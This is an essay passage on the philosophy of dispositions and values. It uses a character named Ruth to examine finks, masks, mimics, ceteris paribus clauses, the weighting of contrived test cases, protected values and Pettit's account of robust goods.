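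As the tests of children's honesty showed, low correlations between single answers are not very surprising, and they don't count against a claim about people in general. But they suggest that Ruth's friends should be careful about what they infer from her holiday, because wanting to understand how a tap works may have little to do with wanting to learn a lottery result a few seconds early.

### Two ways to count curiosity as a value

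One way to fit curiosity into the utility reading is to give information a utility of its own. Bennett and colleagues compared a model in which people cared only about money with one that also subtracted a penalty for as long as they remained uncertain. Each person had her own number, *k*, for how much she disliked uncertainty. The second model fitted 37 of the 40 people better, even after allowing for the extra number. This was a fairly easy test, because the first model gives nobody a reason to pay for information. But participants' choices were also steady across the experiment's seven blocks, as we would expect if *k* were stable.

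A bolder prediction is that we can use someone's *k* for card lotteries to work out how much she would give up to remove the same amount of uncertainty elsewhere. The experiment with heat counts against the simplest version of this prediction. Every coin toss had two equally likely results, so the uncertainty measured by the probabilities alone never changed, but people accepted pain more often when the two sums were larger or further apart. A defender could measure uncertainty by the spread of the sums, and add a term for the pleasure of thinking about a big win. These changes are reasonable, but if we add a new term every time the function fails, we could make it fit anybody's behaviour.

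The same experiment also supports the utility approach in one respect. The level of pain and the size of the sums affected choices independently, as one would expect if people were adding up separate costs and benefits.

The harder problem is that Ruth doesn't want to remove uncertainty for its own sake. She could remove plenty of it by writing down the number plates in a car park. The function would need to give some subjects more weight than others, and nobody can assign weights to subjects she has never come across.

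The alternative is to treat curiosity as a standing way of responding to novelty. In *Ah Motiva 2* (2025), an essay mainly about designing artificial minds, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (tsvibt) describes curiosity as pointing from within a mind towards what it hasn't encountered, understood or made explicit. Someone curious about ants holds her present ideas about ants provisionally, because her investigations may change them. He adds that humans can be curious about many subjects and in many moods.

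His discussion of parliaments makes the contrast with a utility function clearer. Someone who values parliamentary government wants a parliament to settle whatever questions come up, including ones nobody has thought of yet, which is different from preferring particular laws. An observer could later work out a ranking of possible worlds from the parliament's decisions, but the ranking would not be a natural description of the value. Something similar seems true of Ruth, since we could rank the things she wanted to know only after she had wanted to know them.

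The essay offers no experiments, and the lottery studies can't test this idea well, because the result of a lottery raises no further questions. Ruth's friends could test it better by taking her to a weaving shed, if she has never thought about looms. If her curiosity is a standing response to novelty, she should start asking how the shuttle gets across, and the answers should lead her to new questions. She should also give up her first theory when the weaver shows her that it is wrong. If she is bored by everything except lifts and taps, or accepts the first explanation she hears however poor it is, her friends have overstated her curiosity. The approach that gives information its own utility instead predicts how much of her lunch hour she would give up to see inside the loom. That approach would fail if what she gave up for earlier answers didn't help predict how much she would give up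 this time.

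## Sorting contrived counterexamples

Suppose that Ruth's friends take her to the weaving shed and she asks nothing. She stands by the door for ten minutes, never looks at the loom and wants to go home. This seems to count against their claim that she is curious, but then they learn that she had a migraine. Most people would accept the migraine as an excuse, but they wouldn't accept "she didn't feel like it" every time. To explain the difference, we need to know how somebody can have a disposition without showing it. Philosophers have studied this problem mostly through examples involving glasses and electrical wires.

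### Finks, masks and mimics

The *simple conditional analysis* defines a disposition by what would happen if the right condition occurred. On this analysis, a glass is fragile if and only if it would break if struck. David Lewis remarks in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997) that philosophers all used to think something like this. Likewise, Ruth is disposed to help people in pain if and only if she would help if she came across someone in pain. A single failure to help would then prove that she lacked the disposition at the time.

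The philosopher C. B. Martin showed that the analysis is wrong. His example is a live wire, which conducts electricity when a conductor touches it, attached to a device that makes the wire go dead at the first touch. The wire is live while nobody touches it, yet no current would flow if somebody did. The device is a *fink*, a condition that removes or creates a disposition just when someone is about to test it. Martin's device could also work in reverse and make a dead wire live at the first touch. Finks needn't be exotic. Lewis points out that a fast circuit-breaker can be one.

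For a human example, suppose an experimenter wants to test Ruth's compassion. As an actor collapses in front of her, the experimenter injects her with a drug that abolishes compassion within a second, and she steps over the actor. She was as compassionate as ever until the drug took effect. A different drug, given at the same moment, could make a callous man tender enough to kneel and help, but we would learn nothing from this about what he was like that morning.

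A *mask* blocks the response while the disposition remains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) credits this problem to Mark Johnston and Alexander Bird, and illustrates it with a fragile glass in packing material. The glass won't break if someone strikes it, but it is still fragile. Similarly, Ruth might wake from an operation before the muscle relaxant has worn off and hear the woman in the next bed choking. She desperately wants to call a nurse but can't move. Panic could have much the same effect on someone who sees a child fall into a canal and freezes on the bank.

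In *On dispositional masks*, Turyn explains why finks and masks are worth distinguishing. A fink's effect is best explained by the thing losing its disposition, and a mask's by something interrupting the process that normally leads to the response. Turyn adds that a mask may be only partly effective. Bubble wrap might make a glass less likely to break, or let it crack without shattering, and a frightened person might help late or badly.

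*Mimics* produce the response without the disposition. Lewis's example, which he owes roughly to Daniel Nolan, is a styrofoam dish that makes a distinctive sound when struck. A man who hates styrofoam hears the sound, rushes over and tears the dish apart. The dish would therefore break if struck, but it is not fragile. The human counterpart is kindness shown only for pay. When an old man rings his bell, his carer comes, warms his soup and asks about his grandchildren, but she would do nothing for him if the agency stopped paying her. Colm, who leaves his neighbour alone for fear of the police, is another mimic.

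Friend (2023), in *Structural Equations and Analysis of Dispositions*, separates mimics from *tricks*, in which a thing would behave the same way whether or not the condition occurred. An object pulled upwards by a fishing line will rise when we put it in water, but it would have risen anyway. A nephew who visits his aunt every Sunday to play her piano may look attentive when she falls ill, but we can expose him by checking whether he visits any less when she is well. That check won't expose the carer, because she does respond to the old man's bell. We would have to stop her pay, but neither accepting pay nor leaving when it stops would prove that she is unkind, since she may need the money for rent.

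### Lewis's repair

Lewis tried to save the conditional analysis by appealing to a thing's *intrinsic* properties, which belong to the thing itself and not to its surroundings. Leaving out some refinements, he proposed that a thing is disposed to give a certain response to a condition if and only if it has some intrinsic property such that, if the condition occurred and the thing kept that property for long enough, the condition and the property would together cause the response.

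This deals well with finks. Lewis imagines a sorcerer who plans to make a particular glass unbreakable the moment anyone strikes it. The glass has the same structure as the others from its production line. If it kept that structure when struck, it would break, so it is fragile. By the same reasoning, Ruth is compassionate before the experimenter's drug reaches her, because whatever made her compassionate would have led her to help if she had kept it.

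The repair also explains why we shouldn't attribute one person's disposition to another. In Lewis's example, Willie is a weakling and a pacifist, but he has a very big brother who is strong and willing to fight. Anyone who bothers Willie will regret it, but the dangerous disposition is his brother's. Similarly, a shop assistant who gives generous refunds because her manager insists on them may show only the manager's generosity.

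Masks are harder for Lewis's analysis to handle. The glass in its packing keeps its structure when struck and still doesn't break, so the analysis seems to imply that it isn't fragile. Mimics are also a problem, because the styrofoam dish keeps the structure that makes the sound, and that structure helps cause the breaking.

Lewis thought that we could avoid both problems by describing the condition and the response more exactly. A poison, for instance, is a substance that kills people who swallow it *without its antidote*. He suspected that the choice between this description and talk of masks might make no substantive difference. He suggested that fragile things have to break by a certain direct and standard process, which excludes the dish because an angry visitor breaks it. He didn't think every disposition required a direct process. We call HIV a lethal virus, although it destroys the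 body's defences and the deaths result from other infections.

Words for values seem to differ in the same way. "Kind" works like "fragile", because the help has to come from the right process, and helping only for the money doesn't qualify. "Useful to have around" works more like "lethal", since the old man could truthfully say it of his carer whatever her motives.

Schlosser, in *Lewis’ conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, reports a consensus that the problem of masks remains open despite Lewis's analysis. Turyn repeats Stephen Mumford's objection that infinitely many things can mask a disposition, so nobody could list all the exceptions. Mumford preferred to say that a thing with a disposition would respond under ideal conditions. But David Manley and Ryan Wasserman objected that even a sheet of paper would break when dropped if conditions were ideal for its breaking.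 Similarly, Colm would be kind if conditions were ideal for kindness.

### Four questions to ask in order

Ruth's friends therefore can't list everything that might interfere with her compassion. They can still ask how a particular interference worked. When she acts against a value that they attribute to her, four questions are worth asking:

1. *Did she understand the situation?* If she didn't know that anybody would get hurt, she never faced the choice that the claim is about. Her friends can tell her the truth and see whether she acts differently.
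2. *Did the situation change her?* If it removed the value before she acted, her behaviour doesn't show what she valued beforehand. Her friends can look for other signs of the change, and see whether the value returns afterwards.
3. *Did something block her response?* If so, she may have had the value all along. Her friends can remove the obstacle, or look for responses that it left open to her.
4. *Did something else matter more to her?* If so, she may have the value, but it has a limit. Her friends can make the competing consideration smaller and see when she changes her mind.

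The order is useful because a person can't weigh a harm she doesn't know about, and a value can't be blocked if she has already lost it. If she understood the situation and the answer to the other three questions is no, the case counts against the claim. Suppose Ruth knows the button hurts the man next door. She is calm, could easily leave it alone and has nothing to gain or avoid by pressing it, but she presses it. One such act might be a lapse, since her friends said only that she would *very probably* avoid hurting a stranger, but ten would be hard to reconcile with what they meant.

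Each explanation needs evidence other than the failure itself. "She must have panicked, because she did nothing" would excuse anybody. The danger is greatest when Ruth's friends say that something else mattered more to her, since they can always invent a competing value, just as one can always invent a utility function. If they think she pressed the button to protect her reputation, we should expect her to go to some trouble to protect it at other times too.

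An excuse may also weaken the evidence without removing it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that compassionate people help in 90% of emergencies when calm and 30% when panicking, while callous people help in 10% when calm and 5% when panicking. A calm person's failure to help is strong evidence of callousness, because it is nine times as common among callous people (90% against 10%). Failure during a panic is only about 1.4 times as common among them (95% against 70%). If Ruth panicked, her friends should lower their opinion of her slightly, and further if she repeatedly panics and does nothing.

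### A trick, a threat, torture and a bribe

The easiest case is deception. An experimenter tells Ruth that a button opens the blinds, and she presses it four times to get more light. In fact, each press gives the man next door a shock. She doesn't know this, so her behaviour doesn't count against the claim that she values not hurting people. But suppose she hears a scream every time she presses. If she is careful enough to check a lift shaft twice before lowering anything into it, she ought to wonder about the screams. Carrying on without finding out would count against the claim, because caring about a harm normally includes looking out for it.

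A threat to someone's child is different, because she may understand it perfectly. A kidnapper is holding Marta's son, Leo, and will break his arm unless she presses a button that gives a stranger a painful shock. Marta has time to think, nothing prevents her from refusing, and she presses it. Leo's arm mattered more to her than the stranger's pain. To find out whether the stranger's pain mattered to her at all, we would have to make the threat smaller. If she would also press the button to save Leo's bicycle, she places little value on sparing the stranger. It would also help to know whether she pressed only once when the kidnapper would have let her press five times, or begged to take the shock herself, since neither would make sense if she didn't care.

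Torture is harder to classify because its effects may change over time. In the room with the button, Ruth holds out for six hours before sending the jolts to the man next door. During the first hour she is probably weighing his pain against her own. By the sixth she may be so exhausted she can barely think about him, in which case the pain has also begun to change her or block her response. Several kinds of interference can act together, as when the nervous sorcerer in Turyn's story wraps a glass in bubble wrap and then casts a protective spell on it.

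Ruth's behaviour after her release would help to show what the torture did to her. If she is horrified and goes to find the man, her concern for him either survived or came back quickly. If she never cares about strangers again, the torture destroyed that value. Her friends were right that she held it last week, but they can't still say she holds it now. Browning's policemen, who became used to killing, raise the same problem. Showing that a situation changed someone defends a claim about what they used to value, but the longer the change lasts, the less that claim helps anyone who has to deal with them now.

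Suppose that a developer offers Ruth £200,000 to approve a lift with a worn brake and gives her a week to decide, and she accepts. Many people would blame her far more than they would blame Marta or the Ruth who gave in to torture. Her choice shows that she can be bribed, but it leaves open whether she cares about other people's safety, because the money may simply have mattered more to her. Her friends can therefore still say that she values safety. The sum gives a rough idea of how much she cares. If she thought that the brake had a 1 in 10 chance of injuring someone, she accepted £2 million per expected injury (£200,000 ÷ 0.1). If she had refused £500 the week before, she had turned down £5,000 per expected injury.

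Bribes are in one way a better test than torture, because they leave a person's understanding and self-control intact. They also show why the size of the inducement matters. A woman who would approve the same lift for £20 may still place some value on safety, but so little that her friends would mislead people if they wrote in a reference that she valued it.

### When the obstacle is inside the person

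Ruth's migraine and the muscle relaxant are easy to see as things that happened to her. Fear, obedience and addiction are harder to see that way, because they can be lasting features of a person. Suppose Ruth's apprentice has frozen at the sight of blood all his life. He may have a disposition to help injured people that his fear always masks, or he may lack that disposition.

Philosophers disagree about whether a disposition can have an intrinsic fink or mask. Randolph Clarke thinks it can. *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks* (Kittle, 2015) describes two of Clarke's examples. In one, a strong man acquires a condition that saps his strength whenever he touches a heavy object. In the other, from Clarke's childhood, he broke free of the defenders in a game of American football, ran for the goal and dropped the ball. Clarke thinks that he had the ability to score but that his tendency to drop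 the ball stopped him from using it.

Ashwell (2010) argues that anyone who accepts finks and masks should accept intrinsic ones. One of her examples is a poisonous berry with an indigestible skin. People can swallow the berry safely while its skin is intact, but the skin is part of the berry. Removing the skin wouldn't make the berry poisonous, because the berry was poisonous already. Lewis would probably have agreed with her, because he accepted that the same glass could be disposed both to break and not to break when struck, provided that one of these dispositions was finkish.

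The philosopher Sungho Choi rejects all this. He argues that if Clarke is right, we must also credit aluminium with a disposition to rust, and a healthy bird with a disposition to fall in mid-flight. Aluminium has the kind of structure that makes metals rust, but a protective skin of oxide forms when it first meets damp air. A bird is heavy enough to fall, but it can fly. It sounds absurd to call the oxide and the wings masks, and more natural to say that aluminium doesn't rust and birds don't fall.

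Handfield's *Unfinkable dispositions* makes the same point with a variation on Lewis's sorcerer. If the sorcerer enchants the glass in advance, so that the glass itself turns rubbery when struck, it seems not to be fragile, though in an odd way. Handfield also describes two tests that Choi thinks people use. One is whether the thing would respond if the condition occurred, and the other is whether an exact duplicate of it clearly has the disposition. The apprentice fails both, because he doesn't help when he sees blood, and any exact duplicate of him would have the same fear.

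*Finking Frankfurt* (Cohen and Handfield, 2007) compares two people who cannot do otherwise. Laertes stabs Hamlet of his own accord, but Claudius has put a device in his brain that would have forced him to do it if he had wavered. Frankfurt's willing addict gladly takes a drug that her craving would otherwise force her to take. Michael Smith had argued that people like Laertes keep the ability to refrain, since the device only finks or masks it. Cohen and Handfield agree about Laertes, because someone exactly like him but without the device could clearly refrain. They deny that the addict has this ability, because her craving is part of what she is like. Hsiao replies that their argument is inconclusive because it relies on a debatable assumption.

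Cohen and Handfield object that it begs the question to call the addict's craving an outside interference because it isn't part of her "real self". We would need some reason for leaving the addicted parts of her brain out of that self. Ruth's friends would face the same objection if they counted her kindness as part of her real self but not her temper.

Each side's view has an awkward consequence for values. On Choi and Handfield's view, the apprentice is disposed to help injured people *who aren't bleeding*. This is accurate, and useful to know for anyone who might need his help while bleeding. But many failures to be kind have some cause inside the person, and if every inner obstacle removed the disposition, few people would have a general disposition to be kind. On Clarke and Ashwell's view, the apprentice can keep his general disposition to help, but a cruel man might also have a general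 disposition to be compassionate. His friends could say that his cruelty masked it, just as aluminium is supposedly disposed to rust.

To tell these cases apart, Kittle argues that a disposition isn't fully specified until we say in which circumstances the thing is supposed to respond, and how often. An irascible man, for example, may get angry only half the time when people provoke him. A thing can have two opposed dispositions in the same circumstances as long as neither requires too high a rate. If being disposed to fly means flying in 90% of cases, the bird can't also be disposed to fall unless falling in 10% of them is enough. Kittle suggests that the young Clarke might count as disposed to score if he would succeed 30% of the time, and as disposed to drop the ball if he would drop it 20% of the time.

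This seems the best way to treat a person's fear. If the apprentice helps in seven emergencies out of ten and freezes in the other three, we can say he tends to help and that fear sometimes stops him. If he freezes in all ten, it is misleading to say he is disposed to help in such emergencies, even if we feel sure he has a good heart.

But he may still *value* other people's safety, because a value normally involves many dispositions and fear may block only some of them. He might shout for help while he stands frozen, and later he might take a first-aid course or lie awake thinking about the injured man. The cruel man does none of these things. The unwilling addict who throws his supply away is like the apprentice in this respect.

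Milgram's participants already had a tendency to obey, but the experimenter had to trigger it, and many of them resisted when he left the room. Neither he nor their obedience physically prevented them from stopping. Many of them probably continued because not defying him mattered more to them, at least for that hour, than the learner's pain, not because he blocked their response to it.

Treating obedience as a competing motive assumes that someone can have two opposing dispositions at once. Ashwell (2009) argues in *Desires and dispositions* that conflicting desires involve conflicting dispositions to act, as when someone wants coffee for its taste but also wants to avoid it so as to sleep. In *Conflicts of Desire* she appeals to the experience of feeling torn, in which desires seem to pull against each other. If Ashwell is right, people can still have a desire when they act against it, so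 we can say that Marta cared about the stranger while she pressed the button. Choi could describe Marta as disposed to spare strangers when nobody is threatening her children, but that description omits the conflict between her desires.

### What "contrived" can mean

People who dismiss a counterexample as contrived may mean that it is rare, artificial, impossible or designed to defeat the claim. None of these is enough to exclude a case, although some are good reasons to look at it more carefully.

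A failure in a rare situation still counts, though it will matter less often. Interference is often ordinary, as when people wrap glasses before posting them, or fail to help each other because they are tired, distracted or late. A fire in a crowded stairwell is far less common, but if Ruth could see a man on the floor, had room to step round him and trod on him anyway, her friends would learn something important about her.

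This also means her friends don't have to exclude the room with the button while keeping the stairwell. They can ask the same four questions about both. In the stairwell, smoke might hide the man or the crowd might push her onto him. In the room, pain might outweigh her concern for the man next door or wear it away. These differences don't depend on whether she hurts anybody, so her friends can look for them before they know what she did.

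An artificial situation counts as a test of a person's values if she takes it seriously and can still respond. Kittle describes a metallurgist who drops metal rods at between 10 and 20 kelvin, around −260°C, to see which break. The same rods would survive being dropped on a kitchen floor at room temperature, but the laboratory result is still true of very cold rods. Artificial settings are a problem for value claims mainly when people suspect a trick, as some of Milgram's participants did.

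Impossible situations are useful for testing definitions. The simple conditional analysis was meant to define *every* disposition, so Lewis could use a sorcerer as a counterexample. He also pointed out that we can consider a supposition even if it is far-fetched. But a claim about Ruth isn't a definition, and we have no evidence of what she would do if a sorcerer offered her a kingdom for hurting somebody. People may have strong opinions about it, but those opinions would mostly reflect what they mean by compassion, and we would learn very little about her from them.

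The remaining cases are ones that somebody designed to defeat the claim. The designer's motives don't change what the person did. If faulty wiring had produced the room with the button, Ruth's behaviour in it would be just as informative. Design is still a reason for suspicion, because an easy way to make someone act against her values is to deceive her, drug her or leave her no way to respond. We can treat these cases the way Ruth treats lift brakes in her work. She tests a brake by loading the car well beyond its normal limit, and if it slips, she counts that as a failure even though she was trying to make it slip, unless she finds that somebody had greased it first.

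## How wide a range of conditions a value claim must cover

A lift's maker states its maximum load, so Ruth knows what counts as overloading it, but nobody has stated a similar limit for her kindness. Her friends would probably say that she avoids hurting strangers "other things being equal", which philosophers call a *ceteris paribus clause*. Her friends add this qualification to exclude unfair tests, but it is hard to do that without excluding every test she might fail.

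### Other things being equal

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* distinguishes two uses of "other things being equal". In a *comparative* clause, one thing changes while everything else stays the same. "Other things being equal, people avoid the option that hurts a stranger" can be comparative, and researchers can test it by randomly assigning people to different options. With an *exclusive* clause, the claim applies only when nothing interferes. "Other things being equal, birds can fly" means that they can fly unless something stops them, and Ruth's friends usually mean something similar when they describe her.

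The philosopher Marc Lange described the difficulty with exclusive clauses in 1993 and credited it to Carl Hempel. If "Ruth avoids hurting strangers" has no such clause, it is false as soon as she presses the button, and if the clause is unlimited, the claim is empty because it is true whatever she does.

A list of exceptions to a value claim would be endless, and some of them would have nothing to do with the person's mind. Earman and Roberts (1999), in *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos*, discuss an example from Stephen Schiffer, "If a person wants something, she'll take steps to get it". A stronger desire might prevent her, but so might a blood clot in the brain, which nobody can describe in terms of beliefs and desires.

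Lange thinks a clause that excludes disturbances can have a definite meaning without listing them, provided people tacitly agree on what counts as a disturbance. Physicists know that the law of thermal expansion doesn't apply to a metal bar while somebody is hammering both ends of it, even though textbooks don't list this exception. Ruth's friends likewise know that a migraine is an excuse. Earman and Roberts object that astrologers also claim to know when the stars do and don't affect us, without being able to explain it. A community could quietly change what it counts as interference each time a prediction failed. This worry seems more serious for Ruth's friends than for physicists, because her friends like her and may want to excuse her.

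### A promise to explain the exceptions

Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey proposed a stricter rule in 1995. They compared a ceteris paribus clause to a cheque, which is worthless if the person who wrote it can't pay. Whoever uses the clause promises to explain each exception by something that is independent of the claim and also explains more than the exception. Ruth's migraine meets this condition, because it also explains why she took painkillers and drew the curtains when she got home.

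This is close to the earlier demand that every excuse have its own evidence, and it blocks the laziest excuses. But Earman and Roberts showed that it allows absurd generalisations, such as "other things being equal, spherical bodies conduct electricity". A rubber ball doesn't conduct, but its molecular structure explains both why it doesn't and some of its other properties, such as how it responds to heat. Every exception therefore has an independent explanation, even though being round has nothing to do with conducting electricity. Gerhard Schurz showed that it allows "if a person looks to the right, she will see a kangaroo" in the same way.

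A human example might be "other things being equal, people born in March are kind". Whenever somebody born in March is cruel, we can probably find an independent explanation, such as his upbringing or back pain, but we still have no sign that his birthday matters.

Earman and Roberts doubt that Pietroski and Rey could require relevance without relying on the notion of a law, which Pietroski and Rey were trying to explain. That is a serious problem for a definition, but Ruth's friends don't need one. They can change whether an act would hurt somebody, keep everything else the same, and see whether she acts differently. They can also compare people born in March with people born in April.

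Even then, a woman could fail in 95 of 100 cases and have an excellent explanation each time, so Kittle's question of how often she has to succeed remains unanswered.

### Enough cases

In *On linking dispositions and conditionals*, Manley and Wasserman (2008) proposed that, roughly, a thing is disposed to respond to a condition if it would respond in a *suitable proportion* of the possible cases in which that condition occurs. A glass is fragile if it would break in enough of the ways someone could drop it, and what counts as enough depends on the context.

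The proposal deals with finks and masks, because a few cases of interference barely affect the proportion. It also deals with what Manley and Wasserman call *Achilles' heels*. Suppose a sturdy concrete block would break only if it landed on one particular corner at one particular angle. We wouldn't call it fragile, even if somebody were about to drop it at exactly that angle, so that it would break if dropped. The room with the button may be an Achilles' heel for Ruth. If so, being locked in it doesn't make her any crueller than she was before.

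Comparisons also become easier to understand. One glass is more fragile than another if it would break in more of the cases. Perhaps Ruth is kinder than Colm in the same way, because she would act kindly in more of them.

Vetter (2012), in *On linking dispositions and which conditionals?*, argues that Manley and Wasserman need each case to be a *complete centred world*, which is an entire possible course of events with a particular individual and time marked in it. "Somebody drops the glass" isn't specific enough, because whether the glass breaks depends on the height, the floor and much else. But if every detail counts, each situation has endless variations, and even changing a room's wallpaper from green to blue makes a different case.

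### How the weighting decides the result

Suppose we count someone as disposed not to hurt strangers if she would avoid it in at least 90% of cases. Suppose also that Ruth would avoid it in 99% of ordinary cases and 20% of contrived ones, while Marta, who is slightly more careless in daily life but steadier under extreme pressure, would avoid it in 95% of ordinary cases and 70% of contrived ones. Whether each woman meets the 90% threshold depends on how much weight we give to the contrived cases.

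| Weight of contrived cases | Ruth | Marta | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98.2% | 94.8% | Both pass, and Ruth is ahead |
| 10% | 91.1% | 92.5% | Both pass, and Marta is ahead |
| 15% | 87.2% | 91.3% | Only Marta passes |
| 50% | 59.5% | 82.5% | Both fail |

Neither woman's behaviour changes from row to row. Marta overtakes Ruth when the contrived cases have about 7% of the weight, and Ruth fails once they have more than about 11%.

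Counting every case equally doesn't avoid the choice of weights, because a critic can change the score by adding cases. Suppose we start with 1,000 ordinary cases, of which Ruth passes 990, and a critic adds contrived ones, of which she passes one in five. After 130 additions she has passed 1,016 out of 1,130, which is just under 90%, so she fails. After 10,000 additions her score is about 27%. The critic can easily produce new cases by taking the room with the button and changing the time between jolts from ten seconds to eleven, then to twelve.

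Ruth's friends could respond by adding wasps, each in a different kind of glass. If both sides can add cases endlessly, counting them gives no answer. Her score settles at 59.5% if we alternate ordinary and contrived cases, and at 91.1% if we take nine ordinary cases for each contrived one, though the two lists contain exactly the same cases. We therefore have to choose the weights ourselves. It helps to give each *kind* of case a fixed total weight, so that a critic who invents another thousand versions of the room only divides that weight into smaller shares.

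A natural choice is to weight each kind of case by how likely the person is to meet it. This suits an employer who wants to know whether Ruth will be careful at work. But Colm would also pass easily, because he will almost certainly spend his life in places that have police. To tell him apart from Ruth, we have to give a good deal of weight to cases without police, even though he will probably never meet them. Someone choosing guards for a remote prison, where nobody would check on them, should weight the cases this way.

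The weights therefore depend on what the claim is for. This doesn't make the claim arbitrary if the people making it choose the weights before they see the results.

### Values that people call absolute

If Ruth would avoid hurting strangers in every possible case, her score would be 100% however the cases were weighted. Some people claim this sort of consistency for their own values. In 1997, Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca described *protected values*, which people think nobody should sacrifice, even slightly, for any benefit, however large. In terms of utility, violating such a value would be infinitely bad.

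Baron and Spranca found that people treat these values more like rules about acts than preferences about results. For instance, people who hold such a value about forests say they shouldn't buy shares in a company that destroys forests, even if their purchase wouldn't affect the share price or anyone else's behaviour. They also tend to say that the amount of damage doesn't matter.

Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, asked people to look for exceptions. In their first experiment, Leshner read 13 situations to 50 students and asked whether each was unacceptable no matter how great the benefits. On average, 57% of the answers were "never acceptable". The figure was 90% for a company that dumps its rubbish in a river, and 36% for buying clothes from a manufacturer that employs young children. She then asked the students to try to think of a benefit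 that would justify each thing they had ruled out. They thought of one for 53% of those answers, but changed only about 10% of them.

In a later experiment with 63 people, some tried to think of counterexamples to all eight items, some to half and some to none. Among those who tried half, the proportion of values they called absolute fell from 48% to 34% for the items they had thought about, and hardly changed for the others (46% and 47%). In 51 cases, people looked for an exception to a value they had called absolute. They found one in 33 cases, and gave up the absolute claim in 17 of those and kept it in 16. Most of the exceptions involved a trade-off within the same value, such as letting some species die out to save a larger number.

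Even the remaining claims may not have been as absolute as they sounded. Baron and Leshner asked 49 people whether they would approve a new genetically engineered wheat that might do harm, such as causing fatal allergies or wiping out a wild plant. If a harm is infinitely bad, so is any chance of it, because an infinite loss multiplied by one in ten million is still infinite. These are the approval rates when the benefit was certain:

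| Chance of the harm | People who had called the harm absolutely unacceptable | Other people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 43% | 86% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 28% | 72% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 51% |
| 1 in 10 | 8% | 34% |

The same person could be in different columns for different harms. Some people may have treated a one-in-ten-million chance as zero, so Baron and Leshner ran another experiment that also varied how many times the harm would occur. The number of occurrences also mattered, about as much for protected values as for other values.

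Baron and Leshner call protected values "strong opinions, weakly held", which seems fair for the wheat but a little too strong for the counterexamples. In the first experiment, about nine in ten of the absolute answers stayed the same after people were asked to imagine an exception, even though the request hints that they ought to find one. People probably weren't silently leaving out contrived cases either. In another experiment, participants could answer that they could imagine great enough benefits but that such situations "do not happen in the real world". They chose this for only 7% of items, while for 38% they said they could imagine no acceptable situation at all.

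These experiments measure what people declare rather than what they do. Baron and Leshner expect people to break their protected values in daily life, and suggest that guilt afterwards is a sign that people really hold those values. On that view, someone can endorse an absolute rule and still behave like Ruth in the room.

### What a person cannot bring herself to do

Harry Frankfurt, who introduced the unwilling addict, later described a different kind of compulsion. A mother decides, after careful thought, that it would be best to give up her child for adoption, but when the moment comes, she finds she can't do it. Nothing physically prevents her, and she may still think her reasons were good. Frankfurt calls this *volitional necessity*, and says that an act like giving up the child is *unthinkable* for the person.

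Unlike the addict, the mother doesn't want to be rid of whatever stops her from handing over the child, and on reflection she may be glad of it. Ruth's apprentice, who freezes at the sight of blood, would take a pill to cure his fear. The mother would probably be horrified if offered a pill that would let her hand over the child calmly, and that reaction could be used as evidence of what she values.

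The philosopher Bernard Williams took up a similar idea in *Moral Incapacity* (1993). When Ruth thinks about betraying a friend and concludes that she can't, her conclusion expresses her character. This is different from being unable to lift a 200-kilogram motor, where she would fail if she tried. She might still betray her friend by accident, with a careless remark, because the incapacity covers only what she does knowingly.

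People can be wrong about what they could never do. Someone may sincerely say she could never do a thing, then do it the following week. A defender could reply that her character must have changed in the meantime, but that excuse, like any other, needs evidence besides the act itself.

Williams suggested in 1973 that a person might refuse even to consider what he would do in certain monstrous situations, because he thinks there is something mad about working out the best way to commit an atrocity. This is another possible explanation for why some of Baron and Leshner's participants could think of no benefit that would justify removing a dying patient's organs without consent. They may have lacked the imagination, or they may have been unwilling to use it for that purpose. The researchers' questions don't distinguish between the two.

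### Love in improbable circumstances

When somebody loves us, we usually want more from them than good treatment in the circumstances that happen to arise. Philip Pettit built a theory on this in *The Robust Demands of the Good* (2015), which he summarises in *Restating the claims* (2018). Love involves care, honesty involves telling the truth, and respect involves not interfering with people. But to love his wife, a man must not only care for her as things are but also be someone who *would* care for her if things were different, even in extremely unlikely situations. Pettit mentions Oscar Wilde's play about a man whose fiancée insists on marrying somebody called Ernest. A lover should go on caring even if he learned that his beloved had a name he disliked.

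Pettit argues that whether unlikely conditions matter depends on what we want protection from. We want a vaccine to make illness from a virus less probable. When the threat is another person, we also want security, because what happens depends on that person's will. Even if your partner is very unlikely to leave you for gaining weight, you have reason to be glad if your weight is irrelevant to whether he stays, rather than something he keeps under review.

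This explains what is wrong with weighting Colm's cases by their likelihood. The neighbour who parks across Colm's drive is safe only because of the police. Pettit would add that respect, unlike love, should also be backed by law, so the neighbour should want police protection and also want Colm to be a better person.

Pettit says good treatment must persist only while the reasons for it remain, nothing more important overrides them, and the person is still able to act on them. A lover doesn't have to care for you in a way that would put somebody else's life at risk, and he doesn't have to be your slave. Respect for one person could also give way if only a disrespectful act would save life on earth. Illness can excuse a failure too, so the love Barak gave Abby before his depression doesn't become worthless because he would fail her when depressed. But he isn't giving her love during the months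 when he actually withholds his care.

These limits bring back the ceteris paribus clause, since "nothing more important" and "still able" could excuse almost anything. Pettit relies on accepted standards of what excuses people, which resembles Lange's appeal to tacit agreement. This works for familiar excuses but less well for new ones, or where a society's standards are bad. In some places, for example, people might accept "she provoked him" as an excuse for a husband's violence.

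In his review of *The Robust Demands of the Good*, Hurley points out that the limits also create a difficulty for Pettit himself. Pettit is a consequentialist about morality, so he thinks the right act is the one with the best results overall. He suggests that a good person normally acts from love or honesty and consults that principle only when something seems to be going wrong, as a cowboy intervenes only when a cow strays. But if she lies whenever lying would do more good, she may not have the robust disposition that Pettit describes.

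Even behaviour that holds in every circumstance may not be enough for love. Hurley imagines a stranger who has been conditioned to do you favours in every possible circumstance, by a procedure like the one in *A Clockwork Orange*. He might be more reliable than your friends, but you wouldn't consider him a friend. Widening the range of conditions can therefore expose a fair-weather friend, but it can't establish that the stranger cares about you.

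### Whether outlandish cases are fair tests

In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon imagines a ring that makes its wearer invisible and asks whether a just man wearing it would still behave justly. The example is useful even though no such ring exists, because it removes the fear of getting caught. People who defend outlandish cases often compare them to laboratory experiments, which also separate things that normally occur together.

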